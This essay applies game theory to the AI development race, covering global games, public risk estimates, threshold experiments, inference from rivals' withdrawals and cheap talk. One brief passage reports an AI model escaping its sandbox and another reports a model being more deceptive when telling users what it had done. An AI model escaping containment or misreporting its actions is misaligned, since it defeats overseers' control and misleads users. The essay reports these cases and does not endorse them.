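In the email game, A learns the risk exactly. In practice, each developer runs its own tests and gets a somewhat different answer. Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea of a global game in 1993 to describe games in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private reading of the facts.

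*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays *θ* if both invest and *θ* − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays nothing. If both players know *θ* exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. If each player instead sees *θ* with a small random error, there is only one equilibrium, in which each player invests when their reading is above one half. This holds however small the errors are.

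The same reasoning works for A and B when a second racer adds danger. Racing is best below a risk of 0.30 whatever the rival does, and pausing is best above 0.40. Suppose that A's reading is 0.31 and that readings are typically off by about 0.01. A would gain only 2 from pausing if B paused, and would lose 11.25 if B raced, so A would have to be 85 percent sure that B would pause. It can't be, because there is roughly a one-in-four chance that B's reading is below 0.30, in which case B certainly races. So A races at 0.31. B can work this out, so it has less reason to pause at readings slightly above 0.31. Repeating this argument extends the range in which both race upwards from 0.30, and a similar argument extends the range in which both pause downwards from 0.40.

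The two meet at about 0.34. A developer whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be above the cutoff as below it, so it gives its rival a 50 percent chance of pausing. At a risk of 0.34, that chance makes pausing and racing equally good. Morris and Shin point out that players can assume the rival is equally likely to pause or race and pick the better action, without following the whole chain of reasoning.

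If a second racer adds no danger, the same coin-toss rule gives a cutoff of 0.44. But no level of risk then makes pausing best whatever the rival does, and the argument for extending pausing from higher readings to lower ones needs such a level to start from. Both developers race below 0.44. Above it, they may both pause, but they may also race at every reading because each expects the other to race.

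### Adding a public figure

Now suppose everyone also sees a published estimate of the risk. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out the effect in a game with many players, building on earlier work by Morris and Shin. In its example, speculators attack a currency, and the attack succeeds if the share who join exceeds the currency's strength. In the AI version, developers hold back instead of attacking, and the race stops if enough of them do. A developer that holds back gains if the race stops and loses if it doesn't. Nobody knows exactly how many developers must hold back to stop the race.

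The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the square of its typical error (strictly, its standard deviation). With both kinds of reading, there is always a single equilibrium if

public precision ÷ √(private precision) ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

Above this limit, some values of the public reading allow several equilibria. Players with very precise private readings rely mostly on those, and because the readings differ, it is hard for anyone to predict what the others will do. When players rely on the same public reading, they can predict one another much better, so they can hold back or race because they expect the others to do the same.

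A public figure can make several equilibria possible even if it is less accurate than what the developers already know. For example, if the share of developers who must hold back is measured from 0 to 1 and private readings have a typical error of 0.1, their precision is 100, and its square root is 10. A public reading with a typical error of 0.2 has a precision of 25. Dividing 25 by 10 gives a ratio of 2.5, almost exactly at the limit. Any smaller public error makes several equilibria possible, even one nearly twice the error of the developers' own tests. If the typical private error falls to 0.02, the public error must be below about 0.09 to have this effect. In the two-player game that Morris and Shin analyse, the limit lies between about 2.5 and 3.5, depending on how the two errors compare.

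For A and B, the possible outcomes are these, if the private readings are precise and the public figure is precise enough to make the risk nearly common knowledge:

| Does a second racer add danger? | Risk | With private readings only | With a precise public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 to 0.34 | Both race | Both race or both pause |
| Yes | 0.34 to 0.40 | Both pause | Both race or both pause |
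| No | 0.30 to 0.44 | Both race | Both race or both pause |
| No | Above 0.44 | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |

A precise public estimate can make mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If a second racer adds no danger, publication is a gain at a risk of 0.35, because private readings alone would lead both developers to race. But if a second racer adds danger, private readings would lead both to pause at 0.35, and publication makes mutual racing possible again. The theory gives no general reason to expect publication to favour restraint. The developers need some other reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a public rule about what each will do at a given level of risk. Players may also give a public estimate more weight than its accuracy deserves, because they know that the others have seen it.

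Public information can also emerge without anyone publishing an estimate. In Angeletos and Werning's model, players trade an asset before they choose, and its price reveals part of what they know. The price reveals more when their private information is better. Several equilibria therefore return when private errors are very small, although the earlier theory predicted only one in that case. The same happens if players see an imperfect measure of what the others are doing. Investors who watch a listed developer's share price, or developers who watch one another's training schedules, may already be in this position.

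It would be hard to check any of this for real companies. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists as one criticism that the results depend on the relative precision of private and public signals, when it is unclear what those signals are in real life. Nobody has measured how far one developer's private view of the risk differs from another's. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why publication matters than for predicting the effect of a given disclosure.

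### How precise does a public figure have to be?

Laboratory experiments can give everyone the same public figure and vary how precise it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, did this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

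The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others it was a random number from a range centred on 150, and the players knew only the range. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups could cooperate only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips. Giving an expensive chip costs a player €0.95, after the €0.05 the player gets back. If the range is *W* chips wide, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the giver. That covers the cost only when *W* is below 15.8. With a wider range, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

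| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Every group failed in the 140 to 160 version. The wider ranges also made pledges less reliable, although players had the same opportunity to make them.

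An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, published in 2012, separated uncertainty about where the threshold lies from uncertainty about how bad crossing it would be. According to their 2014 paper, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. Most personal and company estimates describe how likely or how severe a catastrophe is, whereas the players in these experiments needed to know how much restraint would be enough to prevent one. Publishing a capability limit that all developers accepted would come closer to meeting that need than publishing a probability of doom, if such a limit exists and anyone can locate it.

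A figure that becomes precise only after the race has started may still help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew they had to raise $120, while others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, a surprise announcement narrowed the range for some of these other groups, to either $84–156 or $108–132. Nine in ten groups that knew the threshold raised $120, the middle of every range. Among the groups that didn't know it, three in ten did so without an announcement, four in ten after the wider range was announced, and seven in ten after the narrower one.

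The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But each version had only ten groups, and the difference between three and seven successes is not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups raised the $132 that guaranteed safety.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment by the same team that gives less reason for hope. In it, 750 people played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version. When groups knew the exact threshold, all of them succeeded if they had to give up half of their money, but only 64 percent did if they had to give up three-quarters. When the higher threshold was uncertain from the start, 28 percent succeeded. Other groups began with a lower, uncertain threshold and learned halfway through that it was higher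 and less uncertain. Of these, 28 percent succeeded at the higher threshold after a moderately precise warning and 36 percent after a very precise one, neither a reliable improvement. Certainty about the danger was evidently less effective when safety was expensive, and pausing a leading AI project would be very expensive.

These experiments resemble the AI race in that there are only a few leading developers, about as many as there were players in a group, and they too make promises they can break. But cooperation was easier in the experiments. Players saw exactly what the others had given, and they trusted the experimenter's figure. A player who gave less kept the money but did not win a market from the others.

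However, developers have much more at stake, and a few companies can meet and negotiate for months. The cutoff of 16 chips comes from the prices in one game, so it can't serve as a standard for AI risk reports. More generally, making an uncertain figure somewhat more precise may achieve nothing until it is very precise.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far, the problem has been that each player looks after its own interests. But developers who cared only about the common good could still go wrong if each acted on its own estimate. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each will act if they think the overall effect is good. Their estimates contain random errors, so whoever acts is likely to be the person who most overestimated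 the benefits.

Suppose that the true value of releasing an AI model is −1, and that each developer's estimate of it has a typical error of 1. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. With *N* developers that make independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.84^*N*.

The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is about 50 percent with four developers and 58 percent with five, even if none of them is reckless, biased or greedy. A joint pause has the same weakness because it requires every developer to take part, so the one least convinced by the idea can block it.

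Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved first share their data and reasoning. If the five developers in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. The improvement would be smaller if they made the same mistakes, for example because they all relied on the same tests. Pooling requires each developer to disclose an estimate that the others can combine with their own, so a vague grade such as "moderate" would be of little use.

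Developers could also correct for the problem without talking to each other, though sharing their views would work much better. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that if nobody else has acted, a sensible person would consider that the others may have seen something that suggests the action is harmful. In one of the post's examples, 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging an action correctly. If everyone with a favourable impression acted on it, a harmful action would go ahead about 99 percent of the time. If they reasoned as the post recommends, each would act on a favourable impression only about 15 percent of the time, and the harmful action would go ahead in roughly 43 percent of cases. A majority vote would bring this below 2 percent.

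This works only if developers respect one another's judgement. A developer that believes its rivals are careless or exaggerate the danger to slow it down has little reason to move towards their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues expect some disagreements to persist after people have shared everything they know. They therefore propose that people leave such decisions to the group or to an existing institution, even if they privately disagree. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to this principle of conformity and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. Pooling estimates is easier to defend, since developers only have to consider one another's evidence before acting and do not have to obey anyone.

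Pooling estimates also doesn't change the developers' incentives. Five developers could agree that a release would harm the world, and each could still gain from being the one to make it.

Disclosure itself can be the action in dispute, because sharing information is sometimes what makes a situation dangerous, as Bostrom and colleagues note. A developer that published full details of how its model helped to design a pathogen would give rivals strong evidence of the risk but also help anyone who wanted to use the method. It could instead publish the result and show the details only to trusted evaluators, but rivals would then have to rely on the evaluators' judgment.

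## What can others infer when a developer or investor withdraws?

Developers that share no estimates can still watch what the others do. If developer B stops training its next model, developer A may suspect that B has found something dangerous, but B may instead have run out of money, built a product that few people want, or changed its strategy. How strongly A should suspect danger depends on how often B would withdraw for those other reasons.

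Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. B would withdraw with probability 0.5 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives A's belief after it sees B withdraw:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.10 ÷ 0.26, or about 38 percent.

In 100 such cases, B would withdraw 26 times, and the risk would be low in 16 of those 26. So A should be more worried than before but still think the risk is probably low.

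Now suppose B has published a risk figure and a rule, fixed in advance, that it will stop if the figure reaches a certain level. B can't easily present a shortage of money as a safety decision, because everyone can see whether the figure has reached that level. If this cuts the chance of a withdrawal at low risk from 0.2 to 0.02, the same formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.116, or about 86 percent.

| What A sees | Chance if the risk is high | Chance if the risk is low | A's belief that the risk is high |
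|---|---|---|---|
| B withdraws, with no published figure or rule | 0.50 | 0.20 | 38% |
| B stays, with no published figure or rule | 0.50 | 0.80 | 14% |
| B withdraws under its rule | 0.50 | 0.02 | 86% |
| B stays, with the rule in place | 0.50 | 0.98 | 11% |

If B stays in the race and publishes nothing, A finds this reassuring and its belief falls from 20 to 14 percent, although B may be just as worried as A. If four rivals each decided independently to stay, A's belief would fall to about 4 percent.

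That reassurance depends on the assumption that a worried developer withdraws half of the time, but it may well keep racing because it expects the others to. Suppose B would withdraw with probability 0.05 at high risk and 0.02 at low risk. A withdrawal would still raise A's belief to 38 percent, because the ratio of the two probabilities is the same. But B's staying would lower it only to 19.5 percent. A developer that is reassured when its rivals stay may be overestimating how free they feel to stop.

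Further withdrawals are new evidence only if they are independent. If a third developer also withdrew without explanation, A's belief would rise from 38 to 61 percent if that developer acted on its own evidence, but should stay at 38 percent if it was copying B.

Others can usually infer less from an investor's exit than from a developer's, because investors have more ordinary reasons to leave, such as needing cash or thinking the price is too high. If a fund would sell with probability 0.45 when risk is high and 0.40 when it is low, a sale should raise A's belief that risk is high only from 20 to 22 percent.

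### How bad news can stay hidden until someone leaves

If rivals find each other's silence reassuring, several can all have bad news and still carry on. Caplin and Leahy (1994) model an industry where this happens in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, and Cunningham (2004) sets out the steps in *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning*. Many small firms begin investment projects without knowing whether demand will be high or low. In each period, every firm gets a good or bad private signal about demand, and either pays to continue or suspends its project, which it can restart for a fee.

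While every firm continues, nobody can tell which firms have had bad readings. Eventually the firms that have had only bad readings suspend, and the others wait one period to see how many did. If many suspended, the others conclude that demand is low and all stop together. If few did, the others continue, and the suspended firms pay to restart.

For example, suppose each reading is right 60 percent of the time and a firm suspends only after five bad ones in a row. In the fifth period, 7.8 percent of firms suspend if demand is low and 1.0 percent if it is high. In a large industry, that difference is enough to show whether demand is low or high. But the firms already had enough information between them after the first period, when 60 percent would have had a bad reading if demand was low and 40 percent if it was high. If they had published their readings, they could all have stopped then,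 without paying for several more periods. Caplin and Leahy also consider an industry with only a few large firms, which is more like AI. According to Cunningham, firms in such an industry continue despite bad readings because they hope to gain market share, so the first suspension comes even later.

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing for an invention that only one can win. Each firm starts with private information about how promising the research is. It then pays to stay in the race, sees only whether its rival is still in, and cannot return once it quits. Both firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success.

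Each firm takes encouragement from seeing the other stay in the race. Suppose readings run from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and a firm with a reading of 4 would quit in month four. Just before then, a rival still in the race must have a reading between 4 and 10, or 7 on average. If the rival quits that month, the remaining firm learns that the rival's reading was only 4. If the remaining firm was already close to quitting, it now quits at once and regrets having stayed so long. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. There is also a quitter's curse, in which a firm leaves and then realises it left too early because its better-informed rival carries on.

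If both readings were public, neither firm would learn anything from the other's exit. Each would leave when its own costs outweighed its prospects, so firms with different costs would almost always leave at different times, the less efficient one first. Publication would shorten the two firms' total time in the race when the survivor's curse would otherwise have occurred. It can lengthen that time when the more efficient firm has a much worse reading than its rival and would have left first without publication.

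This result counts against the hope that publishing risk estimates will help rivals leave together. In this model, the second firm follows the first because it learns something from the first firm's exit. Developers who already knew one another's published estimates would lack that reason and would need a different one to stop at the same time.

Moscarini and Squintani add that when firms with different costs quit together, an outsider can suspect that they had private information. They give the example of "fifth generation" computers, which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe began developing in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But the few machines produced had sold badly, and those publicly known results could explain the exits just as well as private information.

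A third model, in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010), has many players who keep learning. Each player is either suited to a market or not, and a good market suits more of them. A suited player has a constant chance of a success in each period, which only that player sees, while an unsuited player never has one. If a player starts with a 50 percent chance of being suited, and suited players have a 10 percent chance of success each month, a year without success reduces the chance that the player is suited to 22 percent. Everyone sees exits, which are final.

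Most of the time few players leave, because seeing the others stay offsets each player's own lack of success. An exit makes the rest more pessimistic, and each then leaves with some probability. They do not all leave at once, because if they did, the number leaving would reveal so much that each player would rather wait briefly to see it. Each further exit prolongs the wave, and a short period without one ends it. The size of a wave is random, even with a very large number of players. If AI developers behaved like this, one exit could lead to no others or to a mass withdrawal, even if the danger were the same in both cases.

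In Murto and Välimäki's model, very few players leave a good market too early, but players leave a bad market too late because each player's staying encourages the others to stay. If a large group of players shared their private results, they would know which kind of market they were in and could leave on time. *Learning in a Model of Exit*, an earlier version of the work, finds that all players do much worse than they would if they shared information.

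### When a rival's exit makes the prize bigger

These models suit AI in one important way. Leading developers build similar systems by similar methods, so evidence that one system is dangerous is also evidence about the others. But the models leave out the customers, engineers and computing power that a developer would leave for its rivals to take if it quit the AI race. In Murto and Välimäki's game, a player's payoff does not depend on who else is playing. In Moscarini and Squintani's race, a rival's exit does not change the size of the prize or raise the remaining firm's own chance of a breakthrough.

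The earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. In it, *q* is the probability of catastrophe if one developer races, and the probability is 1.5*q* if both do. Suppose "high risk" means a *q* of 0.40 and "low risk" means 0.20. A can then average the two values, weighting each by how likely A thinks it is.

| | B is still racing | B has withdrawn, with no figure or rule | B has withdrawn under its rule |
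|---|---|---|---|
| A's belief that the risk is high | 20% | 38% | 86% |
| Average *q* | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Chance of catastrophe if A races | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| A's payoff from racing | −4 | 44.6 | 25.5 |
| A's payoff from pausing | −24 | 40 | 40 |

B's unexplained withdrawal gives A more reason to think that AI is dangerous. But it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because only one developer is now racing, and A no longer has to share the prize. Racing becomes much more attractive, so A continues. A would pause only if it believed there was at least a 50 percent chance that the risk was high, which requires B's chance of withdrawing when the risk is low to be no more than 12.5 percent.

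The example may be too pessimistic about pausing. It gives A the same 40 whether B has paused or left permanently. If B's customers moved to A while A was pausing, A would have less need to race for them.

A growing prize also changes what A can infer when B stays. Each developer may be staying in the hope that the other will quit first, as in a war of attrition, where the last to quit wins. B's persistence would then show patience or ample funding, so it should not reassure A about the risk.

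In the models of Moscarini and Squintani and of Murto and Välimäki, players become more pessimistic with each month that passes without a success, whereas a developer watching for signs of catastrophe becomes more confident the longer none appear. The developer might therefore never go through the gradual loss of confidence that causes the first exit in those models, and would be more likely to stop after an alarming incident. Caplin and Leahy's model fits better if safety tests keep producing worrying results that developers don't disclose.

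### How firms have responded to rivals' exits

Cunningham tested Caplin and Leahy's prediction on 258 projects to build or upgrade computer-chip plants between 1995 and 2002. Firms suspended or cancelled 39 of them. Across all the projects, Cunningham found no sign that firms followed one another, but they did when a plant was adopting a new technology, larger 12-inch silicon wafers. A 1 percent rise in suspensions elsewhere made firms 3.6 percent more likely to suspend one of these plants and 1.4 percent less likely to suspend a plant using familiar technology. Cunningham suggests that firms using familiar technology already knew their costs and saw a chance to take market share, while firms adopting the new wafers had more to learn from others.

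Frontier AI looks more like the new wafers. But only 28 plants were adopting them, and 12 of those stopped. A shared fall in demand could also explain some of the pattern, even though Cunningham adjusted for sales growth and for conditions in each region and year.

Drug companies also respond in both ways. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drugs in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a rival abandoned a drug that used the same technology for the same market, firms became more than twice as likely to abandon their own. If the rival's drug used the same technology for a different market, exits rose by 18 percent. If it used a different technology for the same market, exits did not change on average, and they fell where there was little competition. Firms reacted less to every kind of news when their own projects were in the final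 stage of trials.

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, reports a similar split in decisions to start phase II trials. Firms started fewer trials after drugs with the same mechanism failed, and more after competing drugs in the same therapeutic class failed.

Krieger's drug results show that firms learn from rivals' exits when the news affects their own profits. They are weaker evidence that AI developers would withdraw when a rival does so over a danger to everyone, even though the leading developers sell similar products based on similar technology. A drug company that sees a similar drug fail learns that its own will probably fail too and earn nothing, whereas a dangerous AI model can still sell very well.

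### Silent, announced and explained exits

A developer can stop without telling anyone, announce that it has stopped, or announce it and give its reasons. If it stops silently, rivals may become less worried about the risk when they should become more worried. Moscarini and Squintani think competitors are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension of research, and rivals who miss B's pause will treat B as still racing. In the Bayesian example, the probability these rivals assign to the risk being high would then fall to 14 percent.

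An announcement without reasons prevents that mistake but leaves rivals' estimate at 38 percent. Reasons can raise or lower that estimate. If B shows that it stopped only because it ran out of money, A's estimate should return to about 20 percent, so an explanation can also prevent a false alarm. Rivals must be able to trust the explanation, and they will trust it more if B visibly gave something up by stopping.

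The content of the explanation also matters, because some dangers are specific to one company. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also followed early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

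A rival could blame the escape on poor security at OpenAI. The evidence of the model's hacking ability would be harder to dismiss, since the rival's next model might have similar abilities. That evidence also comes closer to a published figure with a rule, because OpenAI measured the model against a level it had already defined. Still, at least one rival, Meta, seems not to have followed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts Meta's course with OpenAI's slowdown.

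In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was also more deceptive, for example when telling users what it had done. Rivals could read this as a warning about more capable models in general or as one training run that went wrong. A model that misleads its users is also a worse product, so even a detailed explanation may not show whether a developer cancelled a release for safety or commercial reasons.

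The most useful explanation would include the test results themselves, and there is a precedent for this in drug regulation. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) describes how a US law, the FDAAA, let drug developers see detailed results of rivals' trials. Before the law, they saw only which trials started and which ended early. Cunningham and colleagues find that after a stricter rule in 2017, companies reported results within two years for 75 percent of unsuccessful phase II trials, up from 60 percent.

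Companies also slowed down. After the rule, the median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. Companies followed less than half of phase I trials with another trial within a year, down from nearly 70 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting to learn from one another's results. They acknowledge that other causes, such as rising costs, could have contributed to the changes. But companies were also less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished and not yet reported results, and this was true only after 2017.

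AI developers might likewise delay a training run to see a rival's safety results, which would slow the race without any agreement. But waiting is riskier for them than for the companies in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where a company that waits can still enter the market if the first one fails. An AI developer that waits might find that the race is over. Shared results also do not always slow research. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) finds that competing researchers can experiment more when they share their results than when they keep them private.

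## Why might rivals disbelieve a developer's own risk estimate?

A developer that explains why it stopped, or shares its test results, will influence its rivals only if they believe it. They have reason to doubt it, because a developer can gain by making AI look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

A developer can gain by overstating the danger, because if a rival pauses in response, the developer can catch up or extend its lead. Overstatement may also help bring in strict rules, which favour a developer that already meets them. Understating the danger helps a developer keep customers and investors and get permission to carry on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of the potential harms would fall on third parties, and that firms spending heavily to reduce risk may lose ground to faster competitors. A developer that admits to a serious risk will come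 under pressure to spend that money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts companies' public statements about safety with their incentive to gain market share, but notes that safety can also be profitable if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation.

A developer might want its rivals to think AI is dangerous and its investors to think it is safe. A published estimate reaches both groups, which may discourage the developer from overstating or understating the risk. But rivals can't tell which motive is stronger, so they don't know whether to adjust the figure up or down.

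### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check, such as an executive's personal probability of catastrophe. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such statements are believable, using the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer can believe her if she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is good at it, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

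In most cases, a developer's interests partly match its rivals'. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker in this position will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the speaker can convey.

In a simple version, the danger is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. B knows the score and wants A to believe it is 10 points higher, and A knows this. A can't trust an exact figure from B, because B would add 10 if A believed the figure, and 20 if A subtracted 10. But A can believe B if B reports only "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for scores above 30. A then takes "low" to mean 15 on average and "high" to mean 65. If the true score is 20, B wants A to believe 30. Reporting "high" would raise A's estimate to 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so B truthfully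 reports "low".

| Points B would like to add | Grades that A can believe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 or more | None |

Each grade covers a wider range of scores than the one below it, and the difference in width is four times the amount B would like to add to the score. A developer that wants to sound alarming is therefore least precise about the worst dangers. If B instead wanted A to believe a score 10 points too low, the pattern would reverse, and "low" would cover everything from 0 to 70.

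Rivals may therefore be unable to believe anything more precise than a vague grade, even when the developer has a precise figure. This is a serious limitation because players in the threshold experiments had to know the danger quite precisely before they cooperated. The problem could be worse in practice, since the example assumes that A knows how far B wants to mislead it, and in which direction.

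There is always another equilibrium, in which A ignores whatever B says and B therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible between people who share a language. They think listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Can a promise to hold back mean anything?

Developers also talk about what they plan to do. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate if the speaker would want it believed whatever they planned to do. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes the game Aumann used, in which two players each choose to cooperate or play safe. If both cooperate, each gets 9. A player who plays safe gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not, while a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Both cooperating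 and both playing safe are equilibria. But even a player who intends to play safe would promise to cooperate, because that player gets 8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates.

Developers have a much stronger reason to make false promises. In the earlier worked example, where the risk is 0.35, a developer that races is nearly 59 points better off if its rival pauses.

Charness tested the objection on students in Barcelona, using three versions of the game with similar payoffs. Without messages, both players cooperated in no more than 21 percent of pairings in any version. When one player first sent a written statement of intent, both cooperated in 86 percent of pairings. Honesty alone doesn't explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of those did.

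Behaviour was closer to what Aumann predicted when senders had to choose their move before writing their message. If the same is true of companies, a promise to pause will be more believable if a developer makes it before committing to a training run. Charness also reports a less encouraging experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which both players sent messages. They promised to cooperate 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages.

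Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reply to Aumann with a model in which talk can be informative even though each side always wants the other to hold back. Two countries choose whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of building. If only one builds, it gains a little and the other loses a lot. Most countries would prefer that neither built, but a few have such low costs that they would build whatever the other did.

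Those few can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose that a country loses 10 if it is left behind and gains 0.4 if it alone builds, and that the cost of building is spread evenly across countries between 0 and 8. Then 5 percent of countries have a cost below 0.4 and build whatever they expect others to do. Given a 5 percent chance that its rival builds, a country with a cost of up to 0.88 also builds, which raises the share to 11 percent. The share then rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, until every country builds, although 95 percent of them would have preferred mutual restraint. The chain resembles the one in the global game, except that the countries are unsure of each other's motives rather than of a shared danger.

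Now let each country send either a friendly or a hostile message before it decides. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the countries fall into three groups:

- **Normal** countries have high costs. They send a friendly message, and hold back if they receive one.
- **Fairly tough** countries have lower costs and care most about matching what the other does. They send a hostile message.
- **Very tough** countries have the lowest costs. They send a friendly message to make the other country less likely to build, and then build anyway.

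If both countries send hostile messages, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is only fairly tough. If one sends a hostile message and the other a friendly one, both build. A fairly tough country accepts this outcome because it dislikes uncertainty more than it dislikes an arms race. Its honesty also makes friendly messages more trustworthy, because fewer of the countries sending them are likely to build.

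The table applies their formulas to the example, changing only the gain from building alone.

| Countries that would build whatever the other did | Neither builds, without messages | Neither builds, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 1% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 86% |

Talk can do a lot of good if few players are determined to race. But the players most set on building send friendly messages, as do those who mean them. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and had no intention of keeping to it. A rival that hears a developer call for restraint has to consider that the developer may not intend to hold back.

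Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, or when a faulty warning system makes each side fear that the other will act on a false alarm. The messages they study are about what a country is willing to do, whereas a risk estimate is a claim about the danger itself. A developer that sincerely wants to cooperate could still be wrong about the danger, or exaggerate it to get others to cooperate.

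### When a warning looks like a tactic

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines the problem of exaggerated warnings. In its model, two competing AI labs each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. Because the labs are racing, their warnings look manipulative, and evidence of an imminent danger will not lead them to act together if the rival suspects that the risk has been exaggerated.

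One of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so each sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to trigger joint action. For example, two labs might both be better off doing the safety project together at any risk above 30 percent. If each has resolved to act only above 60 percent, a sound warning of 50 percent will change nothing, even if both believe it, unless they lower their thresholds.

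The other result is that labs can undermine trust in their evidence by sharing only the most alarming parts, even if all of it is genuine. Suppose B runs ten tests, each of which gives an alarming result 60 percent of the time if the danger is high and 30 percent of the time if it is low. A initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high, and has time to examine only three results, all of which are alarming.

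| How the three results were chosen | A's belief that the danger is high |
|---|---|
| Before B ran the tests | 67% |
| B picked the most alarming three | 29% |

If B chose the three tests in advance, three alarming results are eight times as likely when the danger is high as when it is low. If B ran ten tests and picked the worst three, three alarming results are only 1.6 times as likely, because B would find at least three among the ten 62 percent of the time even when the danger is low. A developer that has found a serious danger therefore weakens its case by showing only its worst results.

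According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. One likely reason is that the developer has less to gain from exaggerating if the rival would soon find out. A rival with a similar AI system could run the same tests on it. But the leading developer may discover a danger before anyone else has a system capable of showing it, so the earliest warnings would be the hardest to believe.

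The paper also assesses how easily labs could manipulate current early warning systems, and gives a simplified procedure for scoring warnings. It bases the procedure on *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, or hiding its true aims from its developers. If rivals agreed on a scoring method before anyone had results to score, a developer would find it harder to inflate a warning later.

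### What silence reveals

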